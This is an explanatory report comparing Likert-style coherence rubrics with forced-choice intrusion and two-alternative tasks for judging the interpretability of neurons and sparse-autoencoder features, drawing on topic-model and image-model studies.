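# Likert Coherence Ratings and Forced-Choice Tasks for Judging Feature Interpretability

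## Features, exemplars and two ways of asking about them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of the work involves finding features, which are parts of a network that respond to something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the front of a car. Current methods find thousands of features, but a person may not be able to understand a given one. Researchers have two main ways to check. In a rubric rating, people follow written instructions to score the feature on an ordered scale, often a Likert scale with steps running from something like "not at all" to "completely". In a forced-choice task, people must pick one of several options, only one of which is correct.

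Likert ratings and forced-choice tasks both produce a number, and papers report both as interpretability. But the numbers are of different kinds and measure slightly different things. Understanding why requires some background on what a feature is and what the person judging it sees.

### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. On each token, a neuron takes a value called its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires.

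Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples: a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic.

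The usual explanation for the mixing has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property. Any one neuron therefore helps represent several properties. This can work because most properties are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other. Arabic script, for instance, made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used.

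If superposition is right, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to find such directions. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations on one token, b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f values are zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. One feature fires on Arabic script, whereas even the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

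Papers use the word "feature" differently, and some call the units of an SAE latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a feature both to track a concept and to have a causal effect on what the model does with that concept. The ratings and forced-choice tasks discussed here don't test for causal effects, so this report uses "feature" more loosely, to mean a direction or single unit whose activation is supposed to track one property of the input. Neurons can then be candidates too, which matters for comparing them with the output of an SAE.

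### What the rater sees

People can't tell what a feature represents by looking at its direction in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers run the model over a large collection of inputs, record where the feature fires, and show people some of those inputs, called exemplars. In text, an exemplar is a short excerpt with the activating tokens marked. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses 32-token excerpts and puts double angle brackets around the activating tokens. In an image model, an exemplar is a picture, sometimes with the active region marked. Exemplars may not be readable to a layperson. For features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses stretches of 33 amino acids, each centred on the point where the feature peaks.

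The marks carry much of the information. One dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context. Without the mark, an exemplar for one of these features would just look like a passage about mathematics or whatever the context was.

A handful of exemplars is also a small sample of the feature's activations, and picking only the strongest makes the feature look more specific than it is. For the Arabic feature, 25% of the tokens were Arabic when it was barely active, compared with 98% at activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who inspects only the top examples.

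### Three questions that get confused

A set of exemplars is coherent if a person looking at them thinks they belong together. Coherence depends on the set and the person, whereas monosemanticity is a claim about everything the feature responds to, including inputs that nobody has been shown. People easily infer monosemanticity from coherence, so it helps to ask separately whether the exemplars look alike, whether a person can say what they share, and whether a person can predict which new inputs will activate the feature.

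The answers can differ for the same feature. Bricken and colleagues found three features in one dictionary that fire on base64, a scheme for writing data as strings of letters and digits. Exemplars for all three would look like the same kind of gibberish to most people. One feature turned out to fire more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that its strings decode into ordinary text. A rater who had not noticed this could truthfully have called the third feature's exemplars coherent and described them as "base64" without knowing which base64 strings the feature fires on.

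The exemplars of the cat-and-car neuron, by contrast, fall into two groups that look nothing alike, yet anyone can use the description "cat faces or car fronts" to sort new pictures. So good predictions do not show that a feature is monosemantic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) generated written descriptions of neurons in a recent language model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is strong evidence that the descriptions are useful, but it is also compatible with descriptions that contain an "or", and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

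Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples, even if the person cannot put it into words. Their motive is partly practical. The common automated method has a language model write a one-sentence explanation and then tests that explanation, so a clear feature can score poorly because its explanation is badly written. Barez and colleagues allow for the same possibility, since their definition of a concept does not require it to have a natural human description. The argument for requiring a description is that researchers need to do something with a feature once they understand it, and they can catalogue and dispute a description in a way they cannot with one person's feeling of recognition.

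Researchers still disagree about what counts as one concept. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that the field misread its classic examples of polysemanticity. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now holds that the cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and to foxes. If so, a rater who gave the neuron a low score had missed what its exemplars share. Another of his examples is harder to accept as a single concept, because a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase with no "iy" in it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and said that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.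 The two men disagree despite having seen the same evidence, and two raters given the same exemplars and told to score "monosemanticity" could also disagree over what counts as one concept.

### One feature, asked about in three ways

Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" in mathematical prose and nowhere else. The example is invented, but it has a real model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rather less tidy feature that also fires on some other words that come before a noun. Here are four exemplars, with the activating token in bold:

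1. Multiply both sides by **the** denominator and collect terms.
2. This contradicts **the** assumption that n is prime.
3. Divide by 7 and write down **the** remainder.
4. Every such function satisfies **the** theorem.

In the rating task, the rater reads the four sentences and answers a question such as "How clearly do these examples point to a single concept, from 1 (no common thread) to 5 (one clear concept)?"

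A coherence rating is ordinal, so a 5 is better than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. There is also no correct score to check it against. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in mathematical text. One rater may give it a 5 because every marked word is "the", and a second may give it a 5 because every sentence is about mathematics. They give the same score for different reasons, and both are wrong about when the feature fires. A third rater who has worked out the true rule might give it a 4 because "the, but only in mathematics" seems a strange concept. A bare rating of this kind mostly measures whether the exemplars look alike. Some rubrics, like the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also consider how confident the rater is in an explanation.

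In the odd-one-out version, the rater sees the same four sentences in shuffled order with a fifth mixed in, the intruder, which does not activate the feature: "Leave the dough in **the** fridge until morning." The rater picks the sentence that does not belong. The intruder has a bolded word too, because otherwise the rater could identify it by its lack of bold type.

The feature's score is the share of right answers over many such trials, and someone who guesses will get 20% on average. The format comes from research on topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes. In that research, people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list. Raters don't have to name the common property, and in this trial they could succeed with a half-right idea. A rater who thinks the feature means "mathematics" will pick the dough example, while one who thinks it means "the word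 *the*" will have to guess. If the intruder were "Let **x** be a prime greater than 2" instead, the second rater would pick it and the first would have to guess.

In the **two-alternative question**, the rater can still see the four exemplars for reference. The rater also gets two new sentences without marks, "Square both terms and take the difference" and "Take the last train and walk from the station," and chooses the one they think activates the feature more.

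The score is again the share of right answers, but guessing now yields 50%. This is the most direct test of whether a person can predict the feature's response to something new. The odd-one-out question mixes prediction with spotting a similarity, because the rater has to infer the common property from a set that includes the intruder. Here too, the result depends heavily on the wrong option. The train sentence detects raters who noticed only "the", but detecting those who noticed only the mathematics would require a mathematical sentence without "the".

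Accuracies from the two tasks do not share a scale. A score of 60% is three times the guessing rate with five options and only a little above it with two. A rough repair is to subtract the chance level and divide by the room above it:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This formula converts 60% accuracy to 0.5 for the five-option task and 0.2 for the two-option task. It assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly, and it doesn't adjust for how hard the intruders were to spot. No comparable formula converts a Likert rating of 4 to either score.

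### What rests on the numbers

Researchers mostly collect these scores to compare methods, and some influential comparisons depend on them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored neurons and SAE features on the rubric without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for SAE features, which were scored one slice of their activation range at a time. The scale runs to 14, according to Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the paper among the observations that led the field away from neurons.

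The same paper reports another comparison that gets less attention. A language model read an explanation of each feature and judged whether a given token was one that the feature makes more likely to come next. Its accuracy averaged 74% for SAE features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%. SAE features again scored higher, but the difference is far less stark than in the first comparison. The two gaps need not match, since the second test concerns the feature's effect on the output and uses a model as the judge. Still, the two results give very different impressions of how much the SAE gained.

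Claims of no difference depend just as much on the task format. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared image models using two-alternative forced-choice experiments and concluded that larger models, more data, different architectures and different training schemes did not make individual units easier to understand. The paper acknowledges that its two methods of explaining a unit to people gave only partially correlated results, and that other methods might lead to different conclusions.

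By late 2026, researchers had reopened the argument about neurons, using new measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features, a result that doesn't depend on human judgements of meaning. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. This neuron would seem incoherent to someone looking only at its exemplars, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

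Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and he compares this with the median of 0 from 2023. He acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The model, the tools and the question all changed between the two results, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement is due to the neurons. Finding out would require testing the old and new neurons in the same format, with exemplars chosen by the same rule.

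## How rubric ratings are made and scored

People rated topics for coherence well before anyone rated features. A topic model presents each theme it finds as a list of its most probable words, and some of these lists mean nothing to a reader. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) collected human ratings to test software for separating good lists from bad ones. They trained topic models on 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and drew 237 topics at random. Nine people then rated each topic by its top ten words on a three-point scale, from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful").

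The raters got written guidelines with several examples of each kind. They had to consider whether a topic was coherent, meaningful, interpretable, similar to a subject heading and easy to label. As a rule of thumb, a topic was useful if a person could imagine using it in a search interface to find documents on a subject. All nine raters gave a 3 to the list that starts "space earth moon science scientist" and a 1 to "dog moment hand face love self eye turn young character". The intended use seems to have shaped the second score, since someone might guess what sort of writing that list comes from, but nobody would search a library for it.

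A low rating also doesn't mean that the pattern is an accident. Newman and colleagues point out that the useless topics were stable statistical regularities in the texts. A network may likewise depend on a feature that no rater can make sense of.

The team measured agreement by computing the rank correlation between each rater's scores and the combined scores of the other eight. A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the topics in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the text collection and on how the team combined the other raters' scores. That is high for such a loose question, but it probably helped that the team had picked collections likely to yield topics of unusually mixed quality, since people can agree on an order more easily when the differences are large.

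### Six steps and fourteen points

A topic is only a list of words, whereas a feature also does something to the model's output. The rubric in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn wrote, covers both sides. The rater sees exemplars with the activating tokens in bold, and also the feature's positive logit effects, which are the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. (A logit is the raw score a model gives to each candidate for the next token.) The rater then works through six steps:

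1. Form an interpretation of the feature from both kinds of evidence, looking at weak as well as strong activations.
2. Rate your confidence in that interpretation, from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how consistent the activating tokens are with it, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how consistent the positive logit effects are with it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some of those effects don't fit, check whether they are clearly separated in size from the ones that do. Score 1 if so, and 0 if not or if the question doesn't apply.
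6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The total is the sum of the ratings. The maxima of the five scored steps add up to 15, but no feature can get more than 14. A 3 on step 4 means that every output effect fits, so step 5 doesn't apply and scores 0. That leaves two ways to reach the top, with the steps in order:

3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14

3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 14

In the second case, some of the output effects are inconsistent with the interpretation, but the feature gets the lost point back because those effects differ clearly in size from the consistent ones. Presumably, a few weak inconsistent effects count as noise when there is a group of strong, consistent ones. A feature's score can therefore total 14 even if the rater found some inconsistent effects.

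Five of the rubric's 14 points depend on what activates the feature, and three depend on what it does to the output. The other six depend on how confident the rater is in their interpretation and how specific that interpretation is. A feature can therefore lose nearly half of its possible points because the rater was unsure or their interpretation was vague.

### One rater, 412 scores

Jermyn himself did the blind scoring of 412 activation intervals (slices of a unit's activation range) from 162 features and neurons. He scored each interval separately, but against an interpretation of the whole unit. Bricken and colleagues say they trusted no metric more than human judgement, and that the labour involved kept the sample small.

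They describe features that score above 8 as quite interpretable, though they say they chose this threshold "very subjectively". The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0.

A median of 0 means that at least half of the neuron scores were at the bottom of the scale. Bricken and colleagues take this to mean that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented. On this reading, most neurons failed at step 1, so there was nothing to grade in the later steps. The 12-point gap is strong evidence that this rater could interpret one group and not the other, but it doesn't show how close any of the neurons came to being interpretable.

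The sample is also effectively smaller than 412, because the intervals come from only 162 units, about two and a half per unit on average, and scores from the same unit are not independent when they share an interpretation. The shared interpretation could also let a poorly fitting interval pass the cut-off. If the rater is confident (3), finds the output effects fully consistent (3) and has a specific interpretation (3), the interval gets 9 points and passes even if none of its activating tokens fit. This would be strange for a feature as a whole, but it could happen in a weak interval of an otherwise clear feature if the rater carried the other scores over from the stronger intervals.

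Blinding guards against an author favouring the method the paper promotes. It doesn't show whether someone else would have given the same scores, and a person who helped write the rubric is about as well prepared to apply it as anyone could be. The medians are best read as a measure of how well an expert with time to think could interpret these units in a one-layer model.

### Equal totals, different faults

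In this invented example, a rater interprets two features as "days of the week". Feature A fires only on weekday names, but the tokens it promotes have no visible connection to them. Feature B promotes sensible continuations such as "morning" and "evening", but more than half of the tokens that activate it are unrelated to weekdays.

| Item | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0–3) | 3 | 3 |
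| Activating tokens (0–5) | 5 | 2 |
| Output effects (0–3) | 0 | 3 |
| Separation (0–1) | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

A is the better choice for detecting mentions of weekdays, and B is better for pushing the model towards talking about times of day, but the total doesn't show this because it is the same for both. A third feature could also get 11 while fitting its interpretation perfectly on both sides, if the best interpretation anyone could find was "words in formal writing" and the rater gave it 0 for specificity.

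Adding up the items ignores that each rating is ordinal. The sum counts a step from 2 to 3 on confidence the same as a step from 4 to 5 on activating tokens, and it lets a good result on one item make up for a bad result on another. Suppose we relabel the levels of the token item as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, on the theory that a flawless set of tokens is much better than a nearly flawless one. The levels keep their order, so no judgement has changed, but feature A now has 13 points and feature B still has 11. Reporting a median instead of a mean doesn't solve this problem, because the totals that go into the median are already sums.

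How much this matters depends on the claim. A neuron with a total of 0 is at the lowest level on every item, so it stays at the bottom whatever numbers we assign to the higher levels. The finding that SAE features outscored neurons in 2023 therefore doesn't depend on those numbers, although the size of the gap does. A comparison between two kinds of SAE with medians of 11 and 12 would be much more likely to change if we assigned different numbers.

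The problem also comes up when several people rate a single item. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, reused the three-point topic scale with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected an average of 8.4 ratings per topic and took the arithmetic mean, even though they describe the scale as ordinal. If eight raters split evenly between 1 and 3, the topic gets a 2, the same as a topic that all eight rate 2.

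There is still a decent practical reason to average. The median of nine ratings on a three-point scale can only be 1, 2 or 3, so medians would sort a few hundred topics into just three groups, whereas means spread them out. Newman and colleagues measured agreement both ways. The correlation on the news topics was 0.73 with means and 0.79 with medians, and on the books it was 0.78 and 0.82. The choice made a modest difference there, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which is right.

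### Marking your own interpretation

In the 2023 rubric, the rater looks at the exemplars, writes an interpretation, and then scores how well the same exemplars fit it. Some of the fit is guaranteed because the interpretation was based on those exemplars.

The rater can also trade one item against another. For a feature that fires on "the" in mathematics and occasionally in physics, the interpretation "*the* in mathematics" might get 3 for activating tokens and 3 for specificity, while "*the* in technical writing" might get 5 and 2, one point more in total. The specificity item is meant to discourage such broadening, but its maximum is 3, compared with 5 for activating tokens, so a rater who wants a high total will often do better with a broader interpretation.

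A low score is ambiguous because the feature may be incoherent, or the rater may have missed what the exemplars have in common, as Cammarata believes people did with the cat-and-car neuron. Two raters who interpret a feature differently are grading different claims, even if they fill in the same form.

A rater who writes the interpretation can't be misled by someone else's bad one. Paulo and Belrose criticise automated scoring for penalising clear features when their explanations are clumsy, and this rubric mostly avoids that problem. Other people can also test the rater's written interpretation on new inputs, which they can't do with a coherence rating alone.

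Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, separated the two jobs. They applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models at the time, and chose four features with straightforward descriptions, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A different model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well the text matched the description:

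- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage, allowing for what is common on the internet anyway
- 1: it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text
- 2: it relates loosely to the highlighted text, or relates to the context near it
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text

The grader here had no stake in whether the description was accurate. The strongest activations scored highly for all four features, and scores fell as activation weakened. Templeton and colleagues also used the rubric on random samples and found that SAE features were significantly more specific than neurons.

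In this rubric, "specificity" means how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, whereas in 2023 it meant how narrow the interpretation was. A very broad description could do well on reliability and badly on narrowness, which is presumably why the 0 level discounts whatever is common across the internet. The middle levels also mix two faults, since a 2 can mean either that the description loosely fits the highlighted word or that it fits a different part of the passage.

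The ratings cover only text on which a feature fires, so they don't measure how often it misses text that matches its description. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on only one in ten mentions of the bridge, every one of those activations could still get a 3. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to matching text, because it is hard to generate such text without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly.

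### Simpler questions for more raters

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) asked much less of its raters. The paper introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and tested whether its features were as interpretable as those of Gated and TopK SAEs. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, which were trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B and split evenly among the three designs. For each feature, the rater answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was mostly monosemantic, and added a short explanation where possible. The method closely followed an earlier study of Gated SAEs.

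Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how often each of these answers occurred, with a separate confidence interval for each, rather than converting them to numbers. They therefore didn't have to assume that "Maybe" lies halfway between the other two. It may not lie between them at all, since one rater could say "Maybe" because a feature is mixed, and another because the exemplars are too technical to follow.

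Raters gave similar distributions of answers for the three designs. Each design received 135 of the 405 ratings, so the margin of error for an answer chosen half the time is roughly 8 percentage points either way. The study could therefore rule out a large drop in interpretability but not a small one. That is probably enough, because the paper's main claim is about more faithful reconstruction of the model's activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their interpretability measures track what makes an SAE useful.

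At the other extreme, another 2024 study used a scale from 0 to 100. Volunteers from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety rated features and neurons of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each unit, they saw example contexts, the tokens that activated it most, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was switched off. They then described the unit and scored its interpretability and the complexity of its concept. Random SAE features averaged 52.8 for interpretability, and random neurons averaged 32.6. Among the units that mattered most to a classifier of people's professions, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

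SAE features again scored higher than neurons, but this time the neurons scored about a third of the way up the scale instead of at the bottom. The two neuron scores were produced differently, so they don't show that Pythia's neurons are easier to understand than the ones from 2023. The earlier score is a median from one rater, on a rubric that withholds most of the points if the rater can't find an interpretation. The later score is a mean from several raters, who could give a half-understood neuron 30 out of 100. Those raters still had to decide what 30 meant, so the hundred-point scale is less precise than it looks.

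In the same exercise, raters tended to describe what the passages were about, such as politics, and overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A rater can make this mistake confidently, so a high score may come with a wrong description. Scoring complexity separately was a good idea because it kept a concept's breadth separate from its clarity.

### Rubrics in 2026

More recent rubrics have kept the separate items, but researchers use them differently. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a feature directly from its direction, which required thousands of features paired with reliable descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, has many descriptions, but their quality varies widely. So a language model scored each pair on how coherent the pattern in the exemplars was, how specific the description was, and how consistently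 the exemplars supported it. The team trained only on pairs that met a set standard and applied a stricter "gold" standard to some of the test sets.

This rubric rates coherence and fit separately, unlike the 2023 rubric, so an incoherent feature and a coherent feature with a bad description now get different scores. It also drops confidence and output effects. The scores are now used to select what another model learns from, rather than mainly to compare methods, so any bias in the judge towards, say, tidy topical features would carry over into the descriptions the trained model writes. Meng and colleagues caution that even the descriptions that pass are inferences from exemplars, not established truth.

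*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes output effects central. It gives the example of a feature that fires on words about cats and, when researchers amplify it, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature describes only its input or only its output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had input and output meanings that were not equivalent.

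That figure complicates step 4 of the 2023 rubric, where the rater checks the output effects against a single interpretation of the whole feature. This is reasonable in a one-layer model, because a feature acts directly on the next token. For example, a feature that fires on "the" in mathematics promotes words like "denominator". In deeper models, the link between what activates a feature and what it promotes can be much looser. The instructions allow a strict rater to give the cat feature 0 for its outputs and a lenient one to give it 3 for an interpretation that covers both its activations and its outputs.

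Liu and colleagues handle this by writing three descriptions, one of the input, one of the output and one of the relation between them, and scoring each separately. For the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The score combines the share of the first group that activate it (Act) with the share of the second group that don't (Bnd):

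input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

This score is the harmonic mean of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that are rejected, so it stays low if either share is low. If every matching prompt activates the feature but only 20% of the near misses are rejected, the ordinary average is 0.6 and the harmonic mean is 0.33. The output score is also calculated, from how much of the measured change in token scores the description captures, although a language model labels which tokens match.

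Only the relation between input and output gets a rating in the older sense, on a scale from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (a strongly supported relation). A language model assigns the rating. On a sample of 40 features, its scores had rank correlations of about 0.8 with those of two researchers.

A feature's interpretation succeeds only if it passes all three parts, with at least 0.8 on both input shares, at least 0.5 on the output score and at least 4 on the rating. Under this rule, the weekday feature A would fail on output and B on input, and the record would include which part each one failed. The thresholds are still a matter of judgement, like the cut-off of 8 in 2023, but nobody has to decide how many points of confidence a point of consistency is worth.

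### What a rating can record

Liu and colleagues used a rating only for the one part of their evaluation where they had no measurement. Someone has to judge whether "affectionate language" is a natural thing for a cat feature to promote, and a scale with a few written levels at least makes that judgement comparable across features.

Ratings can also record partial coherence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A rater can give those passages a 1 or a 2 to show that they are related to the concept but aren't examples of it. Each forced-choice answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy over many trials can fall between chance and 100%, but 80% could mean either that the feature is slightly unclear on all passages or that it is perfectly clear on most and nonsense on the rest.

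Tasks with right answers can also capture breadth and output effects. Liu and colleagues test breadth with near-miss prompts, and Bricken and colleagues tested output effects by having a model pick the tokens that a feature promotes. But in both cases someone had to think of the question first. If the weekday feature fired only in railway timetables, it would score as well as a feature that fires on weekdays everywhere in an odd-one-out task where no intruder mentions a weekday. A rater who reads the exemplars can notice the timetables, mark the feature as narrower than it seemed and write down why.

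## How odd-one-out and two-alternative tasks are made and scored

Each answer in a forced-choice task is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide what a rating of 3 means. The difficult part is building the wrong options. A poorly chosen one can give the answer away or be so similar to the right option that nobody could tell them apart.

### Finding the intruder

The first widely copied design came from research on topic models. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words in random order and asked which one did not belong. Five were the most probable words of a topic and the sixth was the intruder. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily pick "apple". In the set "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

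The intruder had to have low probability in the tested topic, since otherwise it might have belonged there, and high probability in some other topic. Without the second condition, many intruders would have been rare words, and people could have picked them for being unusual without noticing what the other five words had in common.

Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns from the texts, because early trials that included them had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge. They told participants to judge words by their meanings and ignore grammar and spelling, which limits what the score covers. Participants following this instruction would have to disregard the clear pattern in a topic made up of past-tense verbs. Researchers who used the same instruction for language-model features would get low scores for features that track grammar.

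A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of people who found the intruder:

precision = (people who picked the intruder) / (people who answered)

Eight Mechanical Turk workers answered each question. The questions came in batches of ten, and each batch paid between 7 and 15 cents. After each question, workers could see the right answer, presented as another user's choice, to make the job more engaging. In small trials, this did not bias later answers.

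A topic can get a low score for two reasons. It may have no theme, so that people's answers scatter across the six words, or people may agree on a wrong answer, a word that does come from the topic. One topic in the study consisted mostly of political words but also contained "taxis", which 87.5% of the workers picked as the intruder. The precision was therefore at most 12.5%, below the one in six expected from guessing. Yet having one stray word in a recognisable theme is a much smaller fault than having no theme at all. Counting how often people chose each wrong word can distinguish the two cases, which the score alone can't do.

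The team used the task to compare three kinds of topic model on news articles and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, was in most cases the best at predicting unseen text, a standard measure of model quality. But people did worst at finding intruders in its topics, so a better score on that measure did not mean more readable topics.

While word intrusion tests whether a topic makes sense as a list of words, a second task, topic intrusion, tests whether the model applies its topics to the documents where a person would expect them. People saw a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics, and had to find the one topic the model had not assigned to the document. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

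### From words to passages

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to the features of sparse autoencoders. They used passages instead of single words because many features activate on more than one token in a context, sometimes on several in a row. They built each trial as follows:

1. Pick a feature, and pick at random one of ten slices of its activation range.
2. Draw four exemplars from that slice.
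3. Draw an intruder from passages that activate other features but not this one.
4. Cut all five to 32 tokens and mark the activating tokens in the exemplars.
5. Mark random tokens in the intruder, about as many as the exemplars have on average.
6. Show the five passages as a numbered list and ask for the number of the intruder.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as the second condition in word intrusion. The intruder is a passage that activates some feature, so it shouldn't stand out as unusually dull or garbled. Step 5 stops people from picking the only passage without marks, but the random marks may still be a clue. A feature's own marks tend to fall on a particular kind of token, whereas random marks can fall anywhere, including the middle of a word. People could sometimes spot the intruder by its arbitrary-looking marks without understanding the exemplars. Marking the tokens that activate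 one of the other features would remove this clue.

The features came from four SAEs trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves. Across 56 features, they averaged 65% correct, where guessing would give 20%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They did only 10 to 20 trials for a typical feature, so one answer could move its score by 5 to 10 percentage points, which makes the average more reliable than the score of any one feature.

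Using the authors as participants matters less here than it would with a rubric, because an author who hopes the features are interpretable can inflate a rating, but that hope doesn't help them find an intruder. The authors did have the advantage of practice. They knew how SAE features tend to behave, and they saw the same feature many times, so they could use what they had learned in earlier trials. To limit this, they mixed the features so that the same one seldom came up several times in a row. The 65% is best read as what well-prepared people can achieve with five short passages.

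### Choosing between two images

The two-alternative task for features comes from research on image models. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test feature visualization, a popular way of explaining what a unit responds to. In this method, software adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates the unit. Researchers disagreed about whether the resulting synthetic images help people understand the unit.

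Participants saw reference images for one unit of the image model Inception v1. The images on one side of the screen activated the unit strongly, and those on the other side activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the centre, and participants had to choose the one that also activated the unit strongly. They answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they were, and then learned whether they were right.

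In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. On correct answers, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

Without any reference images, people scored close to 50%, which is chance level. This control mostly rules out the possibility that people could pick the strongly activating photographs by some other shared trait, such as a clear central object, without knowing anything about the unit. An odd-one-out task can't have the same control because the exemplars are among the options, and removing them would leave only the odd one out.

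A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between participants who knew about this kind of model and those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring for studies with expert participants, but a study this small could miss a modest difference, and experience may help more with marked-up text than with photographs. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units picked for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant.

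Borowski and colleagues kept the units the same and changed the reference images, so the gap between 82% and 92% reflects a difference between two ways of explaining a unit. Researchers can also use the task to compare units or whole models by keeping the type of reference image fixed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers. The answers covered 767 units in nine image models, and 30 people judged each unit.

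The team could not watch participants at that scale, so it required workers to pass at least five practice trials before starting. Workers then answered 40 real trials mixed with five extra trials that had fairly obvious answers, and the team excluded people who failed the obvious ones or answered implausibly fast. No one saw the same unit twice, which prevented the carry-over that Paulo and Belrose had to work around. The instructions didn't mention colours or shapes, because such hints would have made some units easier than others.

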